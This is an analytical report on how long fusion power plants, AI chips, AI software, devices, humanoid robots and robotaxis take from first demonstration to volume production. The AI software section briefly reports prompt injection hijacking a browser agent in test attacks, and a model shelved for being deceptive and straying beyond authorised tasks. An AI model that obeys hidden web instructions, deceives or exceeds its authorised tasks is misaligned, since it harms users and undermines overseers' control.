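John Slough, whose research led to the company but who has since split with it, may be its sharpest critic. He argues that forcing the plasma rings together so fast makes them unstable and that they would lose their magnetic field before enough fusion takes place. Kirtley says that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow.

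Helion's answer to both Lackner and Slough is speed. To test that answer, outsiders would need to know the ion and electron temperatures, the density, how long the plasma lasted and how much energy the machine recovered. Helion has published very little of this in peer-reviewed journals. The record temperature is not enough, because a very hot plasma can still be too thin or too brief to produce much energy. Helion may have good results that it prefers to keep from competitors. But it also has strong reasons to announce net electricity as soon as it can, so the lack of an announcement after almost two years of operation makes it less likely that Polaris is close to producing it.

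### After net electricity

A machine that produces net electricity would still be a prototype. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could generate more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. But he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and the first commercial reactor to arrive around the middle of the century, according to TechSpot. Shutaro Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, told Gizmodo that the largest obstacle is now getting all the systems to work together, rather than plasma physics alone.

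Materials are one reason for the long testing period. Fast neutrons weaken the walls around the plasma by knocking atoms out of place, and they also make the walls radioactive. Engineers can test small samples elsewhere, but whole components need a test like the National Academies' year-long run.

Damage also reduces availability, the share of time a plant can run. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, says a failure in the plasma chamber could force a full shutdown and months of repairs. One three-month repair a year would limit a plant to 75% of its possible output, and two to 50%.

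Tritium supply affects any company that uses deuterium–tritium fuel. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power continuously would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the few tens of kilograms in the world's civilian stock. Half of any stored tritium also decays in about 12 years.

Fusion plants will therefore have to make their own tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can turn lithium into a new tritium nucleus. Some neutrons escape or hit other materials, so designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons. Researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory.

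Helion's preferred fuel would reduce the neutron damage but create another supply problem, because helium-3 is extremely scarce. Helion plans to make it, partly by letting tritium decay. Producing 50 megawatts of fusion power for a year would use about 2.7 kilograms of helium-3. If all of it came from decay, Helion would need a standing stock of almost 50 kilograms of tritium. Fusing deuterium with deuterium makes helium-3 directly, so the tritium stock could be much smaller, but Helion would have to run that process on an industrial scale.

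Different designs also need different components in large numbers. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has to make magnets from superconducting tape, which carries large currents without resistance when cold. It is building its own production lines. Helion has far simpler magnets but needs huge numbers of capacitors and switches. The capacitors for Polaris alone would fill 150 shipping containers.

A plant that fires once a second would fire about 31.5 million times a year, so a switch rated for 300 million pulses would last less than ten years. Helion's *Why subscale systems are critical to commercial fusion deployment* reports a test at that rate in which the switches moved more than 11 gigajoules in total. A 50-megawatt plant would deliver that much energy in less than four minutes. The test shows that the switches can work repeatedly, but it fell far short of years of continuous operation.

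Suppliers may not be ready either. In Commercial Fusion's *Takeaways from a webinar with Helion's Andrew Proffitt*, Proffitt is quoted as saying that Polaris needed wider tubes, so Helion bought machinery from the apparently German firm that had made its earlier ones. Helion also makes many of its own capacitors but still depends on an overseas supplier. Making parts in-house can speed up a prototype, but for volume production the company would have to ramp up several factories at once, and the slowest would limit how many plants it could deliver.

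### What cost studies assume about construction

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) combines cost and technical estimates from 56 publications on fusion power. For magnetic fusion, it uses a typical construction time of eight years for a first plant and six for the tenth. It assumes that plants run at 75% to 90% of their maximum output, depending on the design. The construction times and output levels are all assumptions, because no one has built a magnetic fusion power plant.

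An eight-year construction time is hard to reconcile with official targets. The Department of Energy's milestone programme asked its most advanced applicants for a preliminary design by the late 2020s and a pilot plant running by the early 2030s. If a company finished its preliminary design in 2028 and started construction immediately, the plant would open in 2036. That is within the National Academies' target of 2035–2040 but later than the White House's goal of the early 2030s.

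The eight-year figure also leaves out the delays that are normal for first plants. If fusion plants took 65% longer than planned, the average for nuclear projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, construction would take about 13 years. Interest at 7% on money spent evenly over that time would add about 60% to the construction cost, compared with about a third over eight years. The nuclear average may be too pessimistic for small machines with simpler licensing, such as Helion's, and too optimistic for a large plant using technology that nobody has operated before.

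*Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners of STEP, a British prototype plant due in 2040, are using overruns from other fields in this way, combining nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. A mixed group is reasonable when there are no fusion plants to study, but the result depends heavily on how many projects come from each field. The United States has already cancelled one fusion project, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its builders badly underestimated how hard the parts would be to make.

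Cost studies are also optimistic about how quickly costs will fall after the first plant. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number of plants doubles. Böhnlein and colleagues found that published fusion costs imply learning rates of more than 30%. Experts in another survey considered 8% to 20% feasible. Nuclear power has usually achieved 2% to 15%, though its costs have risen in some countries.

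At a learning rate of 30%, the fourth plant would cost about half as much as the first. At 10%, the industry would have to build about 96 plants to halve the cost. Buyers would have to pay for the expensive early plants, so the learning rate strongly affects whether fusion reaches volume production.

Learning rates are based on the number of plants built and don't measure how quickly anyone can build them. Supplying 1% of American electricity would take about 130 plants of Orion's planned size, running 75% of the time. Building them over ten years would mean finishing one every four weeks. Helion hopes to make its generators in factories and ship them to customers, and it would probably have to, because building each plant as a separate construction project would be too slow.

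### What unfinished cases can show

No fusion company has reached volume production, sold electricity or reported net electricity. There is therefore no average time from a fusion demonstration to mass production, and only minimum times are known for the companies still trying. In 2014 Helion hoped to reach net energy in three years, and 12 have passed. In 2021 it again gave itself about three years, and five have passed.

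The Fusion Industry Association counts more than 50 fusion companies, about twice as many as five years ago, so companies have spent very roughly 190 years in total working on fusion over that period. None has reached net electricity. If each company had the same constant chance of reaching it each year, that chance was probably below 1.6%, because a higher chance would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

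This is discouraging for anyone betting on a particular company, but it is much weaker evidence about the whole industry. With 50 companies, even a 1.6% annual chance for each would give a 55% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year. The true figure is almost certainly much lower, since most of the companies have not built a machine that could produce net electricity. Their chances may rise once they do, so forecasters should give more weight to results from machines such as Polaris and SPARC than to the years companies spent designing them.

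The order of the stages also limits how soon mass production could begin. Suppose Orion reaches full power in 2030 and runs for a year before Helion commits to a second plant. That plant would open in 2037 if it takes the six years that cost studies assume for later plants, or in 2033 if Helion can build it in two years with factory-made parts. In both cases, Helion would then have two plants and would not yet have started mass production.

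## AI chips from design to volume production

Companies that design AI chips have an advantage over fusion companies because factories that can make their product already exist. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia design chips and pay other firms to make them, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A new design can take two or three years from the start of work to paid use, and one took 15 months. The manufacturing methods behind these chips took longer to develop, in one case more than 30 years.

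### From architecture to ramp

Engineers start with the architecture, which determines what the chip will calculate, how much memory it needs and how data will move around it. They then write the logic as code, simulate it to find errors, and lay out the chip's billions of transistors. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analysis written partly with AI, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for an advanced AI chip.

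A finished chip takes roughly six months to arrive after tape-out, unless the customer pays much more for faster service, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gives similar figures of 14 to 20 weeks to process an advanced silicon wafer, plus about six weeks to cut it up, package the chips and test them.

Packaging an AI chip is a large job. A packaging plant has to mount the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Each stack consists of memory chips connected vertically. The processor, memory and base must all be ready before anyone can test a complete chip.

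Engineers then "bring up" the chip, which means switching it on, looking for faults and getting real programs to run. If they find a serious fault, which is common, they change the design and wait again for the factory to make it. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of custom chip projects had a first version good enough for production, and 75% finished behind schedule. The survey covered all kinds of chips, most of them simpler than AI accelerators.

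Meanwhile, other teams design the circuit boards, cooling, network and racks, and write software on simulators so that it is ready when the chips arrive. The time needed for this work and for the production ramp varies with how much of the system is new and how many chips the customer wants.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip for inference, running a trained model to answer requests. Broadcom, an American chip company, turned the design into something TSMC could make. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. A summary at the top of the announcement says "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong if production means making chips for customers, because no chips had been made at tape-out.

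Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) visited OpenAI's laboratory for the research firm SemiAnalysis and, in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the chip's tape-out in November 2025. The work may have started earlier, since OpenAI had already been planning a chip for around a year by October 2024, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Reuters & Bloomberg* (2024).

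OpenAI's nine-month figure is also hard to reconcile with reporting from the time. It implies that the company started the design in February 2025, nine months before the tape-out, but Reuters' sources said that month that OpenAI would finish its first design "in the next few months".

OpenAI may have dropped or greatly changed an earlier design. ETCentric's *OpenAI In-House Chip Could Be Ready for Testing This Year* (2025) described the chip as focused on training, whereas Jalapeño is for inference. However, the reports from October 2024 had already mentioned inference. Or OpenAI may be counting the nine months from when it settled the architecture. In either case, the nine months leave out work that a company starting from nothing would have to do.

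Jalapeño's later dates are better documented. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had been testing actual chips for three months, so the first ones arrived around May, six months after tape-out. OpenAI plans to start deploying them by the end of 2026. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects production to ramp up in 2027 and run at "full tilt" in the first half of 2028.

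This table gives the number of months between each starting point and each later milestone. The last two columns are plans.

| Counting from | To tape-out | To first chips | To first deployment | To full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First planning, about October 2023 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 51–56 |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 42–47 |
| "Initial design", about February 2025 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 35–40 |
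| Tape-out, November 2025 | – | 6 | 13 | 26–31 |

The durations for this one chip range from 6 months to more than four and a half years. The top row applies to a lab that has just decided to make its own chip, and the bottom row to one that has announced a tape-out. A lab that has reached tape-out is still more than two years from full output. The design work that OpenAI says it did quickly takes up only about a quarter of the time from initial design to full output.

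### Has OpenAI deployed it?

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that Jalapeño was processing customers' requests. Tan told investors in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter ending on 2 August, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Those shipments were probably engineering samples, because three weeks after the quarter ended, Shan and colleagues wrote that it would be "some time" before OpenAI had anything beyond such samples.

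The work remaining in August also suggests a small start. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the company was still qualifying the chip for production and maturing its software. A revised version, which does about 25% more work per watt, was in the factory. OpenAI was also collecting reliability data with data-centre operators and planned to continue until January 2027, so any chips it deploys before then will be in use before the reliability tests are finished.

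In OpenAI's June announcement, Tan spoke of deploying "gigawatt scale data centers" with Microsoft and others "beginning in 2026", but Hertz quotes him as calling late 2026 a time of "small prototype development". Both can be true if the gigawatt programme begins with a few racks in 2026, though only the second description indicates how many chips to expect.

OpenAI could still meet its deadline. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that Broadcom expected commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of the year, and that OpenAI expected real volume only in 2027. A single rack doing paid work on 31 December would count as a first commercial unit.

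The power figures give a rough idea of how far that is from volume production. Shan and colleagues describe a two-rack unit that holds 128 chips and needs about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts would take about 80,000 chips, and Broadcom's plan for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 would take just over a million. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower because cooling and other equipment use some of a data centre's power.

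That plan may be hard to meet in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the year's output to come near its end. If half of the million chips came in the last three months, the factories would have to deliver about 170,000 a month, and many of those would not be installed until 2028. Tan also said he meant fiscal years, and Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November. The 1.3 gigawatts may therefore be closer to the capacity of the chips shipped than of the chips in use.

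OpenAI is still looking for data centres to house its Jalapeño chips. The Information reported in December, in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*, that OpenAI might install about 300 megawatts of the chips, roughly 240,000, in a data centre leased from SoftBank-backed SB Energy. SB Energy was still negotiating the loans to build it, at interest rates in the high teens (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*).

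The early forecasts for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip were right about when the first chip would arrive but too optimistic about volume production. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI hoped to have a chip by 2026, and it did. In February 2025 the goal was mass production in 2026, but that date has since slipped by a year or more. Tesla's forecasts for its 4680 battery cell were also too optimistic about volume production.

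### Other companies' chips

Few companies publish tape-out dates, so a comparison has to rely mostly on public announcements and press reports.

| Chip | Work began | First shown | First deployment | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 2013 | 2016 | 2015 | By 2016, inside Google |
| Microsoft's Maia 100 | About 2019 | November 2023 | 2024 | No sign of large-scale use |
| Tesla's Dojo | By 2019 | August 2021 | 2023 | Never; team disbanded in 2025 |
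| Nvidia's Blackwell | Not public | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Quarter ending January 2025 |
| Cerebras's wafer-scale chip | 2016 | August 2019 | Late 2019 | Small sales until about 2024 |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | 2023–2024 | June 2026 | Planned for end of 2026 | Planned for 2027–2028 |

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the fastest case. Google designed, built and deployed it in about 15 months, and had it running applications in data centres 22 days after the first tested chips. The TPU used an older manufacturing process and ordinary memory, and its board fitted into a hard-disk slot in Google's existing servers. Jalapeño needs new racks, a new network and the latest memory, so its team had much more to finish after the first chips worked.

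Google also had an obvious use for the chip and was its own customer. It deployed the TPU before announcing it, so the table lists deployment before the first showing, and the time from announcement to deployment is negative.

Microsoft took longer. It reportedly began work in 2019, showed Maia 100 in late 2023 and started installing it in 2024. Journalists later reported that Microsoft used the chip mainly for internal tests, and that its successor, Maia 200, had been delayed from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it was already running in a data centre in Iowa. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programmes did not succeed, even though they started much earlier than OpenAI's.

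In six years of work, Tesla's Dojo project produced a working chip and reached a first deployment, but it did not reach volume production. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, talked about the training computer in 2019. Tesla showed the chip in 2021 and said production had begun in 2023. In August 2025 the company disbanded the team, and Musk called the design "an evolutionary dead end". He said in early 2026 that work on a later version would restart.

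Nvidia increases production far faster because it sells chips to others and already has the software, suppliers and customers. It announced Blackwell in March 2024. Engineers then found a design flaw that lowered the yield, and Nvidia had to change one of the patterns used to print the chip. It still sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter ending in January 2025, ten months after the announcement. Suppliers spent part of that year fixing overheating and leaks in the racks that hold 72 of the chips.

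Rubin, Blackwell's successor, is a closer comparison for Jalapeño because both chips use the newest memory and were taped out a month apart. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, and customers began receiving systems ten months later, in August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI plans to take 13 months from tape-out to its first small deployment. The difference in volume will probably be much larger than the three-month difference suggests. Nvidia's announcements also need careful reading, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Rubin was in "full production" in January 2026, seven months before customers began receiving systems.

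The start-up Cerebras makes a single chip about the size of a dinner plate from a whole wafer, which most manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. The company was founded in 2016, showed the chip in August 2019 and delivered its first systems that year. Sales remained small, at about $25 million in 2022 and $79 million in 2023. OpenAI has recently begun using Cerebras chips for inference, so large-scale use came about ten years after the company was founded and six after the first deployment. The early delay was partly technical, because nobody had packaged, powered or cooled a chip that size before. The later delay was mostly due to the difficulty of finding enough customers.

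Comparisons like this one leave out designs that were never announced. Meta scrapped its first in-house inference chip in 2022 after a small test and ordered Nvidia chips instead. Intel bought the AI chip company Nervana in 2016, launched its chips in late 2019 and dropped them within months after buying a competing design. In 2025 Intel also decided not to sell Falcon Shores, a planned AI processor. All three projects had rich owners and access to good factories.

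A working chip can still fail because a better one is on sale. These examples are too few to give a cancellation rate, and such famous cases may not be typical.

### Chips compared with the methods used to make them

All these designs depend on manufacturing methods that others had already developed. The strongest example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its 13.5-nanometre light can print much finer lines than the 193-nanometre light used before. But air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

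Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues in Japan made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML delivered two experimental machines to research centres in 2006 and began shipping pre-production machines in 2010. Samsung announced volume production of chips with EUV in October 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019.

The light source caused much of the delay. It fires a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second, and the hot tin emits extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The early sources were so weak that each wafer took too long to print. ASML didn't reach about 250 watts, enough for around 125 wafers an hour, until 2017. Researchers had shown three decades earlier that EUV could print a pattern, but factories needed machines that could print quickly and run continuously for years.

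Other new methods were much quicker:

| Method | Early date | Later date | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | First images, mid-1980s | Volume production, 2018 | About 33 |
| EUV lithography | Experimental machines delivered, 2006 | Volume production, 2018 | 12 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Development began, about 2008 | First graphics cards on sale, 2015 | About 7 |
| Processor and HBM on a silicon base | First chips on a similar base, 2011 | Nvidia's first data-centre chip with HBM, 2016 | About 5 |
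| Broadcom's 3.5D packaging | Introduced, December 2024 | Production shipments, February 2026 | Just over 1 |

The common rule of thumb that a new design on an existing production line takes years and a new production method takes decades is fairly accurate for designs but too simple for methods. In the cases above, designs took from 15 months to about five years to get from first work to first deployment. Among the methods, only EUV took decades, and only if the count starts with the first images.

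The methods differ in how much had to be invented. EUV needed a new light source, new mirrors, new light-sensitive chemicals and a new kind of machine, and no factory could use it until all of them were good enough. The makers of high-bandwidth memory started with ordinary memory chips and had to learn to drill through, stack and connect them. Broadcom's 3.5D packaging, which stacks processors on top of each other as well as placing them side by side, builds on a decade of earlier packaging work. Its 14-month figure also leaves out most of the development, because it starts when Broadcom introduced a finished platform.

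Survivor bias affects manufacturing methods at least as much as the chips. Researchers spent years on X-ray and electron-beam lithography as possible successors to optical lithography, but neither entered volume production for mainstream chips. In the 1990s it was not obvious that EUV would be the one to succeed.

A new factory takes longer than a new chip design but less time than a new manufacturing method. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there four and a half years later, in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. OpenAI considered building its own chip factories, but Fortune reports that it dropped the idea because of the cost and the time they would take. Building them would probably have delayed Jalapeño by years.

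The record of AI chips is therefore a poor guide to the first fusion plants, which have no existing production line to use. EUV is a better precedent, since it also needed several new components to work together reliably for years. The comparison with chips may become more reasonable once a fusion company can make its generators in a factory and wants to introduce an improved model.

### Memory, packaging and buildings

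Access to an existing production line helps only if the line has spare capacity. Broadcom designs chips with six large customers, and Tan told investors in September 2026 that they wanted more than it could supply. He expects Broadcom's sales of AI chips and networking to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again to $230 billion in 2028. He said the supply of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and substrates (the small boards that packaged chips sit on) limits the total.

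Six months earlier, Tan had said Broadcom had "fully secured capacity" of the components it needed for 2026 through 2028, as CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* reports. This is consistent with the shortage, because Broadcom has reserved enough for the sales it forecasts, and those reservations limit how much faster it can increase production.

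According to Shan and colleagues, the Jalapeño chip moves 15.4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, which is HBM4, the newest type. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections that each carry 10 gigabits a second, or 2.56 terabytes a second in total. Each chip therefore needs six stacks, and the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would need more than six million stacks.

Memory makers have little unsold supply. SK Hynix, the largest producer of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Micron, an American competitor, said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand. New factories won't add supply quickly. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and expects its first wafers in mid-2027.

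OpenAI also has to compete for packaging. Futurum Group points out that Jalapeño needs the same TSMC packaging lines as Google's and Meta's chips, and it considers packaging a bigger threat to the schedule than design. Broadcom plans to start making its own substrates in Singapore in fiscal 2027, which should relieve one of the shortages.

The companies ahead of OpenAI in the queue are much larger customers. Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs in 2027, almost four times as much as OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño. In 2028, Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts, including a second chip that was close to tape-out in September. OpenAI would then start ramping up its second design at about the time its first reached full output.

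Customers may receive chips before they have data centres ready to house them. An analyst on the September call added up the customers' plans and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted the sum but said Broadcom had assumed in its forecast that somewhat less would go into operation, because the data centres also have to be ready. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, he said that memory shortages and unfinished buildings could both delay customers' use of Broadcom's chips.

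These limits make a production ramp harder to predict from a designer's own record. OpenAI could fix every fault in Jalapeño by January 2027 and still miss its plan because SB Energy's loan was late or another company had bought the memory. A fast tape-out for OpenAI's second chip would not necessarily make that chip available in volume sooner.

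## AI models, devices, robots and robotaxis from first showing to general availability

AI labs can usually release software faster than chip companies can ship hardware, because they don't have to manufacture each copy. Eight well-documented products from 2024 to 2026 took a median of about four months from first public showing to general release. Robots and self-driving cars have taken years or decades, because companies have to build every unit and a rare mistake can injure someone.

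### Software releases

The gaps in this table start when the developer first showed the product in public. They end when subscribers paying the ordinary price, about $20 a month, could use it in the developer's home country.

| Product | What it does | First shown | General release | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora | Makes video from text | February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 |
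| OpenAI's GPT-4o voice mode | Holds a spoken conversation | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation | Draws and edits pictures | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 |
| Google's Gemini Live camera | Discusses what a phone's camera sees | May 2024 | April 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Reasons through hard problems | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 |
| OpenAI's deep research | Searches the web and writes reports | February 2025 | February 2025 | Under 1 |
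| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | Operates a web browser | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 |
| OpenAI's Dots | Carries out continuing tasks for a user | September 2026 | December 2026 | 2–3 |

The median is probably too long for AI software in general, because developers often release a product the day they first show it. For example, OpenAI began giving users the text version of GPT-4o on the day of its May 2024 demonstration, but the voice mode shown that day took four more months.

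A shortage of computing power can delay a wide release, especially for agents such as Dots, which keep working between conversations. Among personal accounts, OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a small launch would show how people used them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI tested Dots with some $20-a-month subscribers in November. OpenAI opened Dots to all subscribers at that price on 2 December and said more efficient models had made this possible.

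Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent's computing costs $30 per customer each month. The developer loses money on every $20 subscription but not on a $100 one. If engineers halve the computing needed, the cheaper subscription becomes profitable and the same chips can serve twice as many people.

Reliability can take longer to fix. In June 2024 OpenAI postponed the GPT-4o voice mode to improve how it refused some requests and to prepare its systems for millions of users. Apple showed a more personal version of Siri, its assistant, the same month. In March 2025 it postponed the release to 2026, at least 18 months after the first showing, because the software did not work well enough.

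Safety testing delayed Claude for Chrome. Anthropic found that hidden instructions on web pages could hijack the agent in 23.6% of test attacks. New safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. That was still high for software that can send email and buy things, so Anthropic started with only 1,000 users.

Regulation can also make release dates vary by country. OpenAI left the European Union and Britain out of Sora's first release and added them about two months later. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots reached the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland on 2 December. European privacy and AI rules are a likely reason for such delays.

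### Models that labs hold back

Labs also withhold models they could release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

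OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is a delay of about a month for the product line, but GPT-6.1 counts as a failure if each model is tracked separately.

Other models may never get a public name. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

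Gaps measured from public showings are therefore biased. For example, a lab might finish ten models and test each for eight months. It might abandon four without telling anyone, release four on the day it announces them, and show the other two six months before release. An outsider would see six models, all released, with an average gap of two months. But the wait from a working model to release would be eight months, and only 60% of the models would have been released.

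OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and preparing it before releasing it in March 2023. There was no delay between the model's first public showing and its release.

Some products also disappear after a public showing. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and a year later it still had not released it widely. The gaps between public showing and release help predict when customers will get something a lab has already shown, if forecasters allow for cancellation, but they leave out the time between the lab first getting it working and showing it.

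### OpenAI's speaker and other AI devices

OpenAI's first consumer device will take much longer than most of its software to reach general availability. Altman and the designer Jony Ive promoted it in a video in May 2025 (Lovejoy, 2025, *The io device is mysterious and important*). Altman said he had already taken a prototype home. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that he hoped to release the device in late 2026 and eventually ship 100 million.

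By February 2026, OpenAI's first device was expected in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027, despite Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit. If OpenAI keeps to that plan, the first customers will receive the device 19 to 31 months after Altman described the prototype.

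*OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) describes the product as a speaker with no screen but with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. Moving parts wear out, so engineers have to test them over many cycles, a step that an ordinary speaker doesn't need.

A first sale would also be weak evidence of reaching 100 million. The start-up Humane showed its AI Pin, a small computer that clips to clothing, in April 2023 and delivered it a year later. The company hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year but received only about 10,000 orders, and it stopped selling the pin in February 2025. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and most people already owned a phone that did the same things better.

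### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are unusual because factories have built thousands of them before anyone has shown that they can do most of the work their makers promise. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them Chinese. The largest producer, AgiBot, said it had built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th by the end of March 2026. Many buyers were universities, entertainment companies and centres that collect training data, so these numbers don't measure how many robots do factory work.

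Tesla has missed its targets by far more. In January 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 of its Optimus robots that year, though he expected only several thousand. Omdia estimated that it shipped around 150. In January 2026 Musk said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the industry's promises are implausible. His yearly review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), cites one chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, or 1,000 times as many as manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025. Shipments would have to roughly quadruple every year for five years to reach that.

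Brooks argues that the robots' hands are the main problem. Demonstrations mostly show slow pinching, while people can find an object by touch or handle several small ones at once. Walking robots also have to keep their balance, so an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors can make a humanoid fall on someone, though it makes an ordinary factory robot safe. Lighter robots do less damage when they fall, but they can't support an elderly person getting out of bed.

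Parts of Brooks's case were already out of date when he published it. He wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall or recharge themselves, but the Chinese company Unitree had shown robots standing up unaided, and UBTech had shown one changing its own battery. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But his experience is relevant, because his earlier company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with arms but no legs to factories between 2012 and 2018 and still went out of business.

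By mid-2026 Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes the homes in promotional videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Judged by whether they can navigate almost any home, household humanoids have yet to reach a convincing engineering prototype, although some factories can already produce them in large numbers.

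### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars also worked in demonstrations long before anyone could hail one.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns's team has a vehicle driving itself on a motorway near Munich |
| 2007 | Robot cars complete a US military contest on streets with traffic |
| 2012 | Google's prototype drives Brooks on a Californian highway |
| October 2015 | Google gives a ride on public roads with no driver in the car |
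| October 2020 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opens a driverless service in Phoenix |
| May 2025 | Waymo has about 1,500 cars |
| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas |

The first commercial service without a driver came 33 years after the Munich demonstration but only 5 years after Google's first driverless ride.

Waymo's fleet has been doubling about once a year. At that rate, it would reach about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by then, using some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also wants 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

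Waymo fits its equipment to vehicles that carmakers already know how to build, which makes production somewhat easier. But it also needs charging sites, cleaners and remote staff in every city.

Robotaxis are still far from wide use. Waymo now drives about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 15,000. It completed more than 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, but its cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, according to Hubbard's analysis of regulators' data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

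### Why rare failures can set the date

A car that drives well on average may still be too dangerous or too troublesome to send out alone. If it needs help once every 10,000 miles, a private owner would notice this about once a year. Waymo's fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day, so its staff would handle about 55 cases daily. Engineers also learn more slowly as the car improves, because they have to drive ten times as far to see a problem that is ten times rarer.

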